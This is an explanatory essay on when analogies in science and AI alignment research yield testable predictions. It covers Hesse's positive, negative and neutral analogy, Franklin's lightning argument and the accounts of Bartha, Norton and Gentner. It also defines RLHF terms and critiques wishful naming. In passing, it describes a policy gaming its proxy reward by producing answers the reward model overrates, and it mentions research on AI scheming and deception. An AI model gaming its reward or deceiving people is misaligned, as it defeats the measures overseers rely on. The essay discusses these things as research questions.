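# Analogies between alignment ideas and technical methods: when they predict and when they only rename

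## What are positive, negative and neutral analogies?

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people want, and to keep people able to correct the systems when they don't. They often explain a problem by comparing it to something that scientists or engineers already understand. They have compared a system that games its score to a statistical model that fits noise, and the training of an AI system to the evolution of a species. Some treat combining many people's values as a kind of election. Others treat supervising a very capable system as an interactive proof, a computer science procedure in which a weak checker questions a powerful prover.

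Some mappings from alignment ideas to known techniques have led researchers to predictions that an experiment could refute, while others only describe a familiar method in new words. Telling them apart is harder than it sounds because a good new name can feel like an insight. Philosophers since Aristotle have studied the general question of when an analogy teaches us something, lately with examples mostly from physics. A few of their terms make that question much easier to ask about a particular case.

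### Source, target and Hesse's table

An analogy compares two things, or two systems of things, and picks out ways in which they seem alike. An argument from analogy uses those similarities to infer a further one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out such an argument with a source, which is the better-known side, and a target, which is the side somebody wants to learn about. The argument has two premises: the target resembles the source in certain known respects, and the source has some further feature Q. The conclusion is that the target also has Q, or something close to Q. The premises give the conclusion some support, but it can be false even when both are true.

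How much support depends on details that this bare form leaves out. Mary Hesse, an English philosopher of science, brought them into view in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966) by drawing up source and target side by side in two columns. Her simplest table, which Bartha (2015), in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, reproduces, could belong to somebody wondering whether people live on the Moon. With a label added to each row, it looks like this:

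| | Earth (source) | Moon (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | spherical | spherical |
| Air | atmosphere | no atmosphere |
| Inhabitants | humans | ? |

Hesse called the similarities and differences between the columns horizontal relations. For example, the Earth and the Moon are both round, but only the Earth has air. She called the relations within a column vertical. These are usually causal, as when the Earth's atmosphere keeps its inhabitants alive. When the source is mathematical, the vertical relations are logical instead, because a theorem follows from its assumptions.

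We need both the horizontal and the vertical relations to resolve the question mark in the last row. The Earth and the Moon are both round, but this is almost no evidence that people live on the Moon, since being round doesn't help keep people alive. The Moon's lack of air, which people need to breathe, is almost enough on its own to rule them out. A long list of horizontal matches can therefore be worth less than one vertical link, and Hesse included this idea in her conditions for a good analogical argument.

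### Known likenesses, known differences and open questions

The names for the rows of such a table come from two people. The economist John Maynard Keynes supplied the first two names in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). He defined the positive analogy between two objects as the set of properties true of both, and the negative analogy as the set of properties true of one and false of the other. He also distinguished the total positive analogy, which contains every likeness that complete knowledge would reveal, from the known positive analogy, which contains only the likenesses recorded so far. He divided the negative analogy in the same way.

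That division leaves a gap, because a property can belong to one of the total analogies before anybody has found out which. Hesse named the part of the gap that matters for inference. The neutral analogy, in her sense, consists of the features of the source for which nobody yet knows whether the target has a counterpart. (Readers will sometimes find all three terms under Keynes's name. His own definitions cover the positive and the negative.)

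Hesse's stock example is the model of a gas as a crowd of billiard balls in motion. Gas molecules and billiard balls both have mass, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* notes, so mass belongs to the positive analogy. Billiard balls have colours and single molecules do not, so colour belongs to the negative analogy. The neutral analogy contains the features that early users of the model could not place on either side, such as width. A billiard ball has a definite width, so in a crowd it cannot travel far before it hits another ball. If molecules also have a definite width, a smell should take some time to cross a still room, even though the molecules that carry it fly at hundreds of metres a second. Anyone can check this prediction from the billiard-ball model.

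Physicists use a model with a strong positive analogy to investigate its neutral analogy. Ideally, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they eventually sort every neutral item into the positive or negative analogy. For example, Niels Bohr's model of the atom, with electrons on fixed orbits around a nucleus, worked well for hydrogen, but the neutral items turned out to be negative when physicists applied it to atoms with more than one electron.

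The label "neutral" thus describes what somebody knows, and it can change without any change in the gas or the billiard balls. So when judging an analogy, it matters when a person drew it and what they knew at the time.

### Franklin's argument about lightning

The parts of an analogical argument are unusually easy to see in a note that Benjamin Franklin made on 7 November 1749. Franklin had been experimenting with electricity for some years. He believed that all bodies contain a fine fluid, that a body with more than its natural share is positively charged, and that most electrical effects come from the fluid's movement. Lightning regularly started fires in his city, and he wanted to know what it was. *The Key to Electricity* (Weisberg, 2005) prints the note in which he began to investigate.

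Franklin listed twelve respects in which the electrical fluid and lightning agree. Both give light, and the light has the same colour. Both move fast, take a crooked path, are conducted by metals, make a cracking noise and can persist in water or ice. They also tear apart bodies they pass through, kill animals, melt metals, set fire to anything inflammable and leave a smell of sulphur. Franklin had seen pointed objects attract the electrical fluid, but only in the laboratory, and he wrote, "We do not know whether this property is in lightning." He thought it probable that lightning had this property too, since the two agreed wherever anyone could compare them. He therefore wrote "Let the experiment be made" to call for a test.

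Electricity in the laboratory is the source and lightning is the target. The twelve shared properties make up the known positive analogy, and attraction by points belongs to the neutral analogy. Franklin's note includes no negative analogy, which is a weakness because some differences were obvious. Lightning comes from a cloud and covers a great distance, while a laboratory spark comes from rubbed glass and jumps only a few inches. Franklin was in effect assuming that size and origin make no difference to how points behave.

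A vertical relation made the bet reasonable. In Franklin's theory, the light, the crack, the melted metal and the attraction by points were all effects of a single fluid. If lightning was that fluid, it had to have the thirteenth property as well as the other twelve. If he had believed that the twelve properties merely happened to occur together in electrical experiments, their presence in lightning would have given him much less reason to expect another.

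Franklin's prediction could only have come from the neutral analogy. Anyone who had watched a storm knew that lightning gives light and makes a noise, so he would have learned nothing about his idea by testing those properties. He could not have used a known difference either, because he would have known beforehand that the prediction was false. He did not yet know whether points attract lightning. If tall pointed metal had drawn nothing from a thundercloud, that would have been evidence against the claim that lightning is electrical.

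Any analogy's predictions about its target come from its neutral analogy at the time it is stated. If the neutral analogy is empty, the comparison may still help a teacher or a reader, but it gives an experimenter nothing to test.

Thomas-François Dalibard did the experiment first. On 10 May 1752, a storm cloud passed over a pointed iron bar forty feet high in a garden at Marly in France, and the people Dalibard posted there drew sparks from it. Franklin flew his kite in Philadelphia afterwards. Nobody knows whether he had heard the news from France by then, as Weisberg says. The kite had a sharp wire at the top and a key near the lower end of the string. Nothing happened for a while, but then Franklin saw loose threads of the string stand up and repel one another, as they would on a charged conductor. He put his knuckle to the key and got a spark.

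Weisberg takes this as the experimental confirmation that lightning is an electrical discharge, and that seems right. It is weaker evidence about points in particular, since on Weisberg's account both experimenters used pointed metal and neither compared it with a blunt piece. The lightning rod, which Franklin described in print in 1753, supplied some more evidence. Twenty years later he reported from London that lightning had damaged no house with a rod, and that wherever it had struck such a house, the point had received it. However, he counted only three well-attested cases.

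Another of Franklin's analogies from those years failed. The sea often glows at night when disturbed, and Franklin knew that rubbing a glass globe against a cushion draws up electrical fluid. He supposed that particles of salt and water rub together in the same way, so the sea might be the main source of the charge in clouds. But when he shook salt and water together, he could not produce the glow, and even real seawater lost it after some hours in a bottle. By January 1752 he had grown doubtful and wondered whether wind rubbing against trees might charge the clouds instead. The sea's glow actually comes from living organisms. The analogy was as reasonable as the one about lightning, since it had a source, some likenesses and an open question, and Franklin could find out by a simple experiment that it was wrong.

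### What people use analogies for

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes several uses of analogy, of which prediction is only one. These uses call for different standards, so an analogy can suit one use and not another.

The most modest use of an analogy is in discovery, where it suggests an idea that then needs its own evidence. The chemist Joseph Priestley thought in 1769 that every discovery not due to accident came about with the help of analogy. That is probably too strong, but examples are easy to find. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds as remedies for spasms. Their chemical structure resembled that of morphine, and one of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect that pharmacologists had previously seen only with morphine. Schaumann guessed that meperidine might share morphine's narcotic effects as well. It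 took tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and finally people to show that it was an effective painkiller.

A second use of analogy is to make a hypothesis plausible, meaning worth taking seriously before anyone has tested it. Schaumann's mice did this too, by giving him a reason to run the tests. The support can be very weak. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid pointed out that the other planets circle the sun as the Earth does, take their light from it, turn on their axes and in several cases have moons. He concluded that it was "not unreasonable to think" that living creatures inhabit them. Charles Darwin made a similarly modest claim for his comparison of natural selection with the breeding of domestic animals and plants. In a letter of 1860 he wrote that the comparison, together with what he knew of the struggle for existence, made his hypothesis probable "in some very slight degree", enough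 to justify testing whether it explained a large number of facts. Some historians dispute that this describes his reasoning. If it does, most of the support for his hypothesis came from the facts it explained, and the analogy gave him a reason to test it against them.

At the other end of the range, an analogy can support strong predictions. The equations for the flow of an ideal fluid have the same form as those for the stresses in a twisted bar. An engineer can therefore find the stresses in a planned structure by running water through a system of pipes and measuring the corresponding flow. Within the limits of the idealisation, this is as good as a deduction, though real water and pipes bring complications. The inference depends on the shared equations rather than any resemblance between water and steel, so it is as safe as the assumption that both systems obey those equations.

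Analogies can also steer a research programme for years. Some nineteenth-century physicists studying spectral lines, the separate colours of light that a hot gas gives off, treated atoms as tuning forks. Because a vibrating fork produces tones in a regular pattern, they searched the spectra for the same pattern. Quantum theory later explained the lines in an entirely different way. The analogy had given physicists a place to look and expectations against which new findings stood out, but it was wrong as an account of the atom. Descartes's correspondence between geometry and algebra was more successful and eventually unified the two fields. An unproductive analogy can also do worse than fail, because researchers can become so used to it that they begin, in a phrase the encyclopedia takes from Stepan, to "construct… data that conform to it".

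Bartha mainly distinguishes analogies that guide a research programme from analogies that support one particular argument. A guiding analogy behaves like a metaphor. It offers a striking picture, and its words change meaning as the research goes on. In a single argument, the meanings must stay fixed, since otherwise Q might mean one thing in the premise and another in the conclusion. Much confusion about analogies in alignment research comes from mixing up the two kinds. One person defends a comparison as a picture that suggested good experiments (a generative analogy), and another then cites it as a reason to believe a definite claim about AI systems. The comparison may not support that claim, even if the experiments were excellent.

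### Terms from machine learning

In alignment research, at least one column of the table usually comes from machine learning, the branch of computing in which a program improves at a task by adjusting its own internal numbers. A few machine learning terms recur.

*Training data* are the examples a model learns from. *Test data* are examples that developers hold back to check how the model does on cases it wasn't trained on.

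*Overfitting* happens when a model learns accidental features of its training data along with the real pattern. The textbook example is a curve that bends to pass through every noisy measurement. The usual sign is that error keeps falling on the training data while rising on the test data.

A *policy* is the rule a system uses to choose an action in a given situation, normally by assigning a probability to each possible action. For a language model such as a chatbot, the actions are pieces of text, and the policy assigns a probability to each way of continuing the text.

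A *reward model* is a model that scores answers. Developers train it on people's choices between pairs of answers, so that it learns to predict the preferences of people who aren't available to judge.

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the policy produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

A *proxy reward* is the score that training raises in place of something developers cannot measure directly or cheaply. In RLHF, the reward model's output is a proxy for what people want. A policy can raise it by giving better answers or by finding answers that the reward model overrates.

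The last term needs a formula. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a new distribution P and an old distribution Q over the same outcomes, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The divergence is measured in nats because the formula uses the natural logarithm, and it is zero only when P and Q are identical. Suppose a model answers a question "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with probability 0.1, and training moves both probabilities to 0.5. The "yes" term is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9), or about −0.29, and the "no" term is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.80, so the divergence is about 0.51 nats. For the reverse change, it is only about 0.37 nats. The order of P and Q therefore matters, and KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense. In RLHF, developers use it to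 measure how far training has moved a policy from its starting point, and they commonly subtract a multiple of it from the reward to keep the policy from moving too far.

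## What makes an inference from analogy sound?

The obvious way to judge an argument from analogy is to count likenesses and differences. If two things agree in many respects and differ in few, they will probably agree in another, and each extra likeness should make that a little more probable. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill reasoned that if we know A and B fairly well, and they agree in nine of ten known properties, then B has a nine in ten chance of sharing any further property of A.

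### Why counting likenesses fails

Mill's calculation requires a settled list of properties, and no such list exists. Franklin counted the light of a spark and the colour of that light as two of his twelve points of agreement. He could have merged them, or made a separate entry for every species of animal that a shock can kill, and his score would have changed without his learning anything new about lightning. The people who draw up these lists are also seldom neutral. Mill's calculation would make sense if the properties were drawn at random, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an advocate of an analogy picks out likenesses and a critic picks out differences.

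Even on a neutral list, some likenesses would not support any inference. The philosopher Peter Achinstein showed this in 1964 by comparing the relation "has the same colour as" among swans with "is congruent with" (has the same length as) among line segments. The two relations match perfectly on three logical properties. Every swan has the same colour as itself. If one swan has the same colour as another, the other has the same colour as the first. And if swan A has the same colour as swan B, and B has the same colour as C, then A has the same colour as C. All three properties also hold for congruent segments.

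The relations "same colour as" and "congruent to" are both reflexive, symmetric and transitive. Swans of the same colour are commonly found in groups, but it would be absurd to infer that congruent line segments are too, because whatever makes swans flock together has nothing to do with those three logical properties. Adding more likenesses of this sort would not make the conclusion more probable.

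Textbooks advise looking for more likenesses and fewer differences, knowing both of the things being compared well, and not concluding too much. These guidelines can conflict. The philosopher Susan Stebbing found Thomas Reid's argument for life on other planets "not unplausible" because he concluded so little, while Mill seems to have rejected it because nobody knew much about the planets.

### Shared appearances and shared equations

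Hesse tried to say which likenesses are relevant. She set three requirements for an acceptable argument from analogy in science:

- *Material analogy.* Source and target must share some observable features, which people could recognise before they had a theory of either.
- *Causal relations.* Cause and effect must connect the relevant features of the source, and there must be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of cause works in the target.
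- *No essential difference.* Nobody must have shown that the target lacks a property or causal relation that is central to the source.

Achinstein's argument clearly fails the causal requirement. Hesse's requirement of material analogy is more contentious because it rules out analogies based only on mathematics.

Sound and light have a material analogy. People knew that a cliff returns a shout and a mirror returns a face long before they had a detailed theory of either. A formal analogy is different: the two sides share a mathematical structure, whether or not they look alike. The standard example compares electric current in a wire with fluid in a pipe. Ohm's law covers the wire and Poiseuille's law covers the pipe:

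$$\Delta v = iR \qquad\qquad \Delta p = \dot{V}k$$

Here Δv is the voltage difference between the ends of the wire, i is the current and R is the wire's resistance. For the pipe, Δp is the pressure difference between the ends, V̇ is the volume of fluid that passes each second, and k is a constant for that pipe and fluid. The two laws have the same mathematical form.

An engineer can use this analogy to make predictions. When two wires are joined end to end, the same current runs through both and their voltages add, so the pair behaves like one wire with resistance R₁ + R₂. By the same algebra, two pipes joined the same way behave like one pipe with constant k₁ + k₂, ignoring any disturbance at the joint.

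The analogy extends only as far as the shared equation, which doesn't specify how R or k depends on the width of the wire or pipe. Doubling the radius of a wire cuts its resistance to a quarter, because the wire has four times the cross-section. Doubling the radius of a pipe cuts k to a sixteenth, because fluid clings to the wall and moves fastest in the middle, so a wider pipe has more room and also lets the fluid in the middle move faster. Applying the rule for wires to pipes would therefore give an answer that is wrong by a factor of four. Poiseuille's law also assumes a viscous fluid in smooth flow, and it fails once the flow turns turbulent.

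Hesse thought formal analogy "useless for prediction" when the corresponding terms have nothing else in common. Her example was Mathieu's equation, which describes both an elliptical membrane and the equilibrium of an acrobat. Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, objects that her requirement counts against the analogy between gravity and static electricity, whose fields obey the same law apart from a sign. That analogy was very productive. Joseph Priestley knew that a hollow charged sphere exerts no electrical influence on things inside it, and that a hollow shell of uniform density likewise exerts no gravitational force on things inside it. He also knew that gravity weakens with the square of distance, and in 1769 he correctly suggested that electrical force does the same.

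Hesse's demand for material analogy looks too strict in light of some cases from twentieth-century physics and from mathematics. The philosopher Mark Steiner argued that physicists such as Schrödinger, who partly guessed the form of a relativistic wave equation, relied on mathematical similarities with no known physical basis, and he thought their success should puzzle us. Paul Bartha has replied that one can break these arguments into steps and find a physical basis for at least one of them. Doreen Fraser's work makes that reply harder to defend. She studied how physicists carried renormalisation group methods, which track how a system's description changes with scale, between classical statistical mechanics and quantum field theory. The physical differences between the two fields are large, and she concluded that the reasoning was formal throughout. Mathematicians have never had observable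 likenesses to work with when they draw analogies.

Her causal requirement, as she stated it, is also too strict. A theorem does not cause the theorems that follow from it, so the requirement would exclude all analogies in mathematics. The encyclopedia adds a counterexample from physics, saying that Franklin knew his thirteen properties were strongly correlated but knew of no causal connection among them. This example is less clear, because Franklin believed that a single fluid produced them all.

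The requirement of no essential difference has a subtler fault, which is that nobody can say which differences are essential until they know what someone wants to infer. Early theorists of heat treated it as a fluid that flows from hot places to cold ones, and the comparison helped them develop the theory of conduction. Then Joule and others showed that heat can turn into work, so the total amount of heat is not conserved. Hesse held that this made the analogy unacceptable, because conservation is so central to the theory of fluids. The difference does defeat any argument that a steam engine must give back all the heat it takes in. But inside an iron bar that is warming at one end, no heat turns into work, and the equations of flow still predict how the warmth spreads.

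### When a closer match makes a weaker argument

In 1983, the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed that people understand an analogy by matching relations, and that they largely ignore whether the objects look alike. In the old comparison of an atom with the solar system, an electron doesn't look like a planet, but in both systems a central body attracts smaller ones, and this attraction causes them to go round it. The causal link is a higher-order relation, meaning a relation between other relations. Gentner's systematicity principle is that people are more likely to carry a feature over if it belongs to a connected system of such relations than if it stands alone. She and her colleagues built a program, the Structure-Mapping Engine, that finds the best match on this basis.

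As psychology, the theory has held up well. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, reports broad agreement that people align relations in this way and prefer connected systems. The same research suggests caution about analogies that come to mind unprompted, because surface resemblance affects which ones people think of. In one experiment, people had to make a persuasive case about a situation that had the same structure as the plot of a popular film they had seen. 70% of them used the film when the situation also resembled it on the surface, compared with 30% when the two shared only their structure.

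Gentner's theory has problems as a standard of soundness, where a more connected match counts as a better argument. In 1993 the planetary scientist Christopher McKay drew an analogy between Mars and the frozen lakes of Antarctica: microbes live in those lakes, so simple organisms might exist on Mars too. Mars is very cold today, but it was warmer 3.5 billion years ago. Present-day Mars therefore matches Antarctica more closely than ancient Mars does, so by the systematicity principle the lakes should be better evidence for life on Mars now than for life there then.

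Here, a difference in temperature makes the argument stronger. Cold hinders life, yet microbes survive in the lakes, and organisms that can survive in the cold should find it easier in a milder climate. A score based only on the pattern of relations cannot reflect this, because it treats "cold hinders life" and "water supports life" alike, as two causal links.

In Gentner's account, a good match yields candidate inferences, which people must then check against what they know of the target. The match doesn't guarantee that the inferences are true. That seems right, but it leaves soundness to be settled by the checking. Other psychologists, including Lee and Holyoak, argue that people process causal analogies differently from mathematical or perceptual ones, which Gentner's side disputes. Whichever side is right, someone using an analogy to learn about Mars still has to find out how cold affects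 microbes.

### Rectangles, boxes and the steps of a proof

Bartha starts from the vertical relations instead. His articulation model requires two things of an argument from analogy. The first is a *prior association*, a clear statement of how the known features of the source lead to the feature Q that is to be carried over. This connection can be a cause, a proof, an explanation or a statistical correlation. The second is *potential for generalisation*, which means there must be no compelling reason to think that the same connection could not hold in the target.

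Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, turns this into a test. The critical features of the source are the ones that the connection uses. An argument passes if at least one of them has a known counterpart in the target and none is known to lack one. Bartha claims only that the conclusion of a passing argument is worth investigating.

Bartha illustrates the test with a school problem. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. With a perimeter of 20 centimetres, an 8 by 2 rectangle covers 16 square centimetres, a 6 by 4 covers 24, and a 5 by 5 covers 25. The analogous conjecture is that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. To judge whether the analogy supports this conjecture, Bartha asks for the proof of the rectangle result instead of counting the ways in which boxes resemble rectangles.

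1. Call the sides x and y. The perimeter is fixed, so half of it is fixed too, and x + y = c for some constant c.
2. The area is xy. Since y = c − x, the area is x(c − x).
3. At its maximum, a smooth curve of this kind has slope zero. The slope of x(c − x) is c − 2x, which is zero when x = c/2.
4. Then y = c/2 as well, and the rectangle is a square.

The proof uses a formula for area, a formula for perimeter, the assumption that the perimeter is constant, and a theorem of calculus about maxima. The volume of a box has a formula of the same kind, xyz. If we take the perimeter of a box to be the total length of its edges and keep that fixed, then x + y + z = c. Calculus also has a theorem about maxima for functions of two variables. Every critical feature of the proof has a counterpart for boxes, so the conjecture is worth trying.

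In this case we can settle the question by calculation. The volume is xy(c − x − y). Setting its slopes in x and y to zero gives 2x + y = c and x + 2y = c, so x, y and z all equal c/3, and the box is a cube.

Somebody still has to judge which quantity in three dimensions corresponds to a perimeter. The encyclopedia's version of the example keeps the box's surface area constant, not the total length of its edges. The cube has the largest volume in that version too, though the algebra is messier.

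In a second pair of examples, both inferences go from triangles to tetrahedra, and the test still distinguishes the good one from the bad one. A median of a triangle runs from a corner to the midpoint of the opposite side, and the three medians always meet at one point. One proof starts with equal weights at the corners. Two of them balance at the midpoint of the side between them, so all three balance on the line from that midpoint to the third corner, which is a median. The same is true for each corner, so all three medians pass through the balance point. The same reasoning works with four equal weights at the corners of a tetrahedron (a pyramid with four triangular faces), so its four medians, which run from each corner to the balance point of the opposite face, also meet at one point.

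The three altitudes of a triangle, which run from each corner at right angles to the opposite side, also meet at a point. The four altitudes of a tetrahedron usually don't, so likenesses between triangles and tetrahedra aren't enough to make the inference sound. A standard proof for triangles shows why the result doesn't carry over. The lines through each corner parallel to the opposite side form a larger triangle, and the original corners are the midpoints of its sides. Each altitude crosses one of these sides at its midpoint and at right angles, so every point on the altitude is equally far from the two ends of that side. The altitudes therefore meet at the point equally far from all three corners of the larger triangle. In three dimensions, the matching construction puts each original corner at the balance point of a face of a larger tetrahedron. The proof fails there because the balance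 point of a triangle is usually not equally far from its three corners.

Cangiotti and Nappo object that on Bartha's model the strength of an argument depends on which proof somebody picks for the source. They use the medians as their example, and they have a point. A person who had proved the theorem by a method that works only for flat figures would have less reason to expect it in a tetrahedron than a person who had thought of the weights, so the verdict does depend on what people know. But if Bartha's test is meant only to show whether a conjecture is worth pursuing, one proof that seems to carry over is enough, and another proof that doesn't is no evidence against the conjecture.

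### Local facts or general criteria?

Norton doubts that any list of requirements is enough to make an inference from analogy sound. He starts with the barest form of the argument: S₁ has property P, S₂ resembles S₁ in having M, so S₂ has P. Many false conclusions fit this form. Astronomers once took dark areas on the Moon for seas. Physicists knew that sound and water waves travel through a medium, so they supposed that light waves did too, and called the medium the ether. Adding a causal condition does not rule these out, because sound does depend on air. Philosophers respond with further conditions and finer categories of argument, but Norton thinks these always leave gaps that someone has to fill by judgement.

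He concludes that a fact about the two particular systems, never a schema, licenses an analogy. He calls it the fact of analogy. His clearest case is Galileo's discovery in 1610 that the Moon has mountains. Through his telescope, Galileo saw bright points appear in the dark region ahead of the advancing sunlight, grow, and join up with it. On Earth the rising sun lights the tops of mountains before the plains, and Galileo inferred that he was seeing the same thing on the Moon.

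Norton thinks Galileo's argument for mountains on the Moon depends little on the Moon's resemblance to the Earth. It depends mainly on the fact that the moving dark patches on the Moon are shadows, formed by straight rays of sunlight. Given that fact, the rest is geometry. A ray that grazes the Moon at the edge of the light and goes on to strike a peak forms a right-angled triangle with lines from the Moon's centre, and from this Galileo worked out a height of about four miles for the tallest mountain. He could have used a face turning towards a lantern instead of the Earth, since the light catches the tip of the nose first. The risk he took was in accepting that the patches were shadows and not, say, an effect of some vapour that bends light.

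Bartha agrees that this works well for Galileo, who had independent knowledge of how light behaves, but replies that in many other cases the shared fact is what people are trying to find out. A mathematician can see that the cube is a good guess without knowing the general theorem that covers rectangles, boxes and their counterparts in higher dimensions, which comes later, if at all. If a sound analogy needs an established fact that covers both sides, Norton gives no guidance to somebody who doesn't have one yet. In the encyclopedia's entry, which he also wrote, Bartha makes the stronger claim that if we accept Norton's theory, most arguments from analogy have no useful criteria.

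The two disagree most directly about the tuning-fork picture of the atom. A vibrating string produces a lowest frequency and overtones at two, three, four times that frequency and so on, so the ratio between any two of its frequencies is a ratio of whole numbers. George Stokes and George Johnstone Stoney thought the separate lines in a spectrum might arise similarly. In 1871 Stoney found that three of the four main visible lines of hydrogen have frequencies in the ratio 20 : 27 : 32, as if they were the 20th, 27th and 32nd harmonics of one very low note.

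The ratio was real, but the explanation was wrong. In 1885 Johann Balmer published a formula for the wavelengths of hydrogen's visible lines. In terms of frequency f, it is

$$f \propto \frac{1}{4} - \frac{1}{n^2}, \qquad n = 3, 4, 5, 6, \ldots$$

For n = 3, 4 and 6 the formula gives 20/144, 27/144 and 32/144, which is exactly Stoney's ratio. For n = 5 it gives 30.24/144, so the remaining line would have to be harmonic number 30.24, but harmonic numbers must be whole. The lines also get closer together as n grows and approach a limit, whereas the overtones of an ideal string are evenly spaced and have no limit. Niels Bohr's 1913 theory explained the formula by electrons jumping between orbits, with n as the number of the orbit, and not by anything vibrating like a string.

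But the physicists who searched for harmonics were right to look for whole numbers. Balmer's formula contains a whole number for each spectral line, although that number doesn't identify a harmonic.

Bartha thinks Stoney's inference was reasonable until the evidence turned against it. Norton (2020), in *Author's responses*, accepts that on his own theory it never had any warrant, because the supposed shared fact was false, and adds, "That is just as it should be." He says he is concerned with what justifies an analogy, not with how scientists find good ones. Norton (2026) still holds that background facts are what warrant inductive inferences.

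Norton's standard seems right for a claim that somebody wants others to believe. It would have been little help to a physicist in 1871 deciding whether to spend a year measuring spectra, because nobody then knew whether the shared fact was true. Bartha's standard suits that decision, as long as nobody mistakes "worth investigating" for "probably true".

### The link inside the source

Although these accounts disagree, they require much the same work from anyone using an analogy. Hesse would ask what causes Q in the source, Bartha would ask for the proof or mechanism that leads to Q, and Norton would ask for the fact that justifies the inference. Even Gentner's principle favours features that belong to a connected system, though it ignores the direction of the connections. Anyone using an analogy therefore has to explain how the source's known features lead to Q, in enough detail for a critic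 to see what each step relies on.

Once the steps of the inference are written down, most differences between source and target stop mattering, because they wouldn't break any of the steps. Water is wet and electric current isn't, but this doesn't affect what happens when an engineer joins two pipes end to end. Other differences do break a step. Fluid clings to the wall of a pipe, so a rule about thicker wires fails for wider pipes, however well the two systems match in other ways.

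## How can a prediction be told from a new name for a known method?

An analogy that contains no inference can't be unsound, because it has no reasoning step that could be wrong. It can still look like a discovery, because readers may assume that everything they associate with the borrowed word also applies to the new thing.

### Wishful names

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), Drew McDermott complained that AI researchers would call a data structure GOAL, or a program's main loop UNDERSTAND, before showing that the program understood anything. He wrote that such a researcher was "merely begging the question" and would mislead himself most of all (quoted in Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, 2021). McDermott proposed calling the loop G0034 instead, and then trying to convince somebody that G0034 implemented some part of understanding (also quoted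 in *wishful mnemonics*, 2023).

One of McDermott's examples was the General Problem Solver, a puzzle-solving program from the late 1950s. He thought its makers should have called it the Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher, which describes what it did and would have caused less excitement.

Mitchell extends the complaint to tests that researchers name after the skill they hope to measure. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) cites a study of one such test, a set of "reading comprehension" questions about news stories. A reader could answer 73% of the questions from a single sentence, and only 2% required several sentences. The rest were ambiguous or contained errors. A high score on that test is evidence of skill at finding sentences rather than of reading comprehension in general.

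Lipton and Steinhardt use "suggestive definition" for a technical term with a flattering everyday meaning, which brings in connotations without anyone having to argue for them. For example, fairness researchers took "disparate impact" from American discrimination law and used it for simple equations that compare how a model treats different groups. Policymakers could then think that a model that satisfies the equation also complies with the law.

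A name can also stand in for an explanation. Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a neural network during training, and it usually makes training faster. Its inventors said it works by reducing "internal covariate shift", a change in the distribution of those signals as the network learns. Lipton and Steinhardt point out that the inventors never said how to measure this change, yet later papers repeated the explanation as established fact. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues added random noise after the normalisation to make the distributions shift again. The networks trained about as well as before, so reducing the shift is probably not why batch normalisation works.

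"Dropout: A Simple Way to Prevent Neural Networks from Overfitting" handles a similar analogy better. The method randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The paper compares this at length with sexual reproduction, but keeps the comparison in a section headed "Motivation", and readers can use the method without accepting the biology.

In psychology, the jingle fallacy is assuming that two different things are the same because they share a name, as Improbable Research's *Science fallacies in the Jingle Jangle Jungle* (2020) explains. The jangle fallacy is assuming that one thing is two because it has two names. Alignment research is vulnerable to both. *Rigor in AI* (2025) lists "value alignment" among the terms with competing definitions, and researchers also disagree about what "incoherence" means when applied to a model's errors.

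Some borrowed words are worth keeping. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on scheming by AI systems, sets a standard for "deception": the system must mislead another agent while privately keeping an accurate representation of the facts. An experimenter who establishes both has learned more than that the system gave a false answer. Without evidence of the private representation, it is safer to say only that the answer was false.

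### Facts predicted and facts fitted

If a claim remains once the borrowed words are removed, its author may still have shaped it to fit known results. Philosophers call this accommodation and contrast it with prediction, in which a theory has a consequence that nobody had verified when the theory appeared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) defines predictivists as those who hold that predicted evidence confirms a theory more strongly than accommodated evidence does.

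*Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* records that Mill and Keynes both rejected this view. A simple argument for their side is that whether a theory implies a fact is a matter of logic, so it doesn't depend on when the fact was discovered. Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science, disagreed. In 1970 he held that a research programme makes progress only if it keeps predicting novel facts.

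Barnes's *The Paradox of Predictivism* distinguishes three accounts of what "novel" means. For Lakatos, a fact was novel if nobody knew it when the theory appeared. In 1973, Elie Zahar proposed that a fact is novel if the theorist didn't build the theory to fit it, even if everyone already knew the fact. In Alan Musgrave's 1974 account, a fact is novel if other theories don't already explain it.

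John Worrall has defended a version of Zahar's idea, and an example from astronomy shows its appeal. Mars usually drifts eastwards against the stars, but every two years or so it runs backwards for some weeks. Astronomers had known this for well over a thousand years before Copernicus. In Ptolemy's system, with the Earth at the centre, Mars moves on a small circle whose own centre moves along a larger one, and astronomers set the size and speed of the small circle to match what they saw. Copernicus didn't need the small circle to explain the reversal. If the Earth and Mars both go round the sun and the Earth is faster, Mars must appear to run backwards whenever the Earth overtakes it. The Earth is then between Mars and the sun, so Mars must also be opposite the sun in the sky when it runs backwards, as it always is. Although the reversal was already known, it supports Copernicus's theory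 because he didn't have to adjust the theory to produce it.

History doesn't clearly show that scientists give a theory extra credit for predicting a result before it is observed. In 1818 Siméon Poisson deduced from Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light that the shadow of a small disc should have a bright spot at its centre, and François Arago then observed the spot. This is the standard example of a bold prediction, but *State of the field* notes that scholars including Worrall have disputed what it shows.

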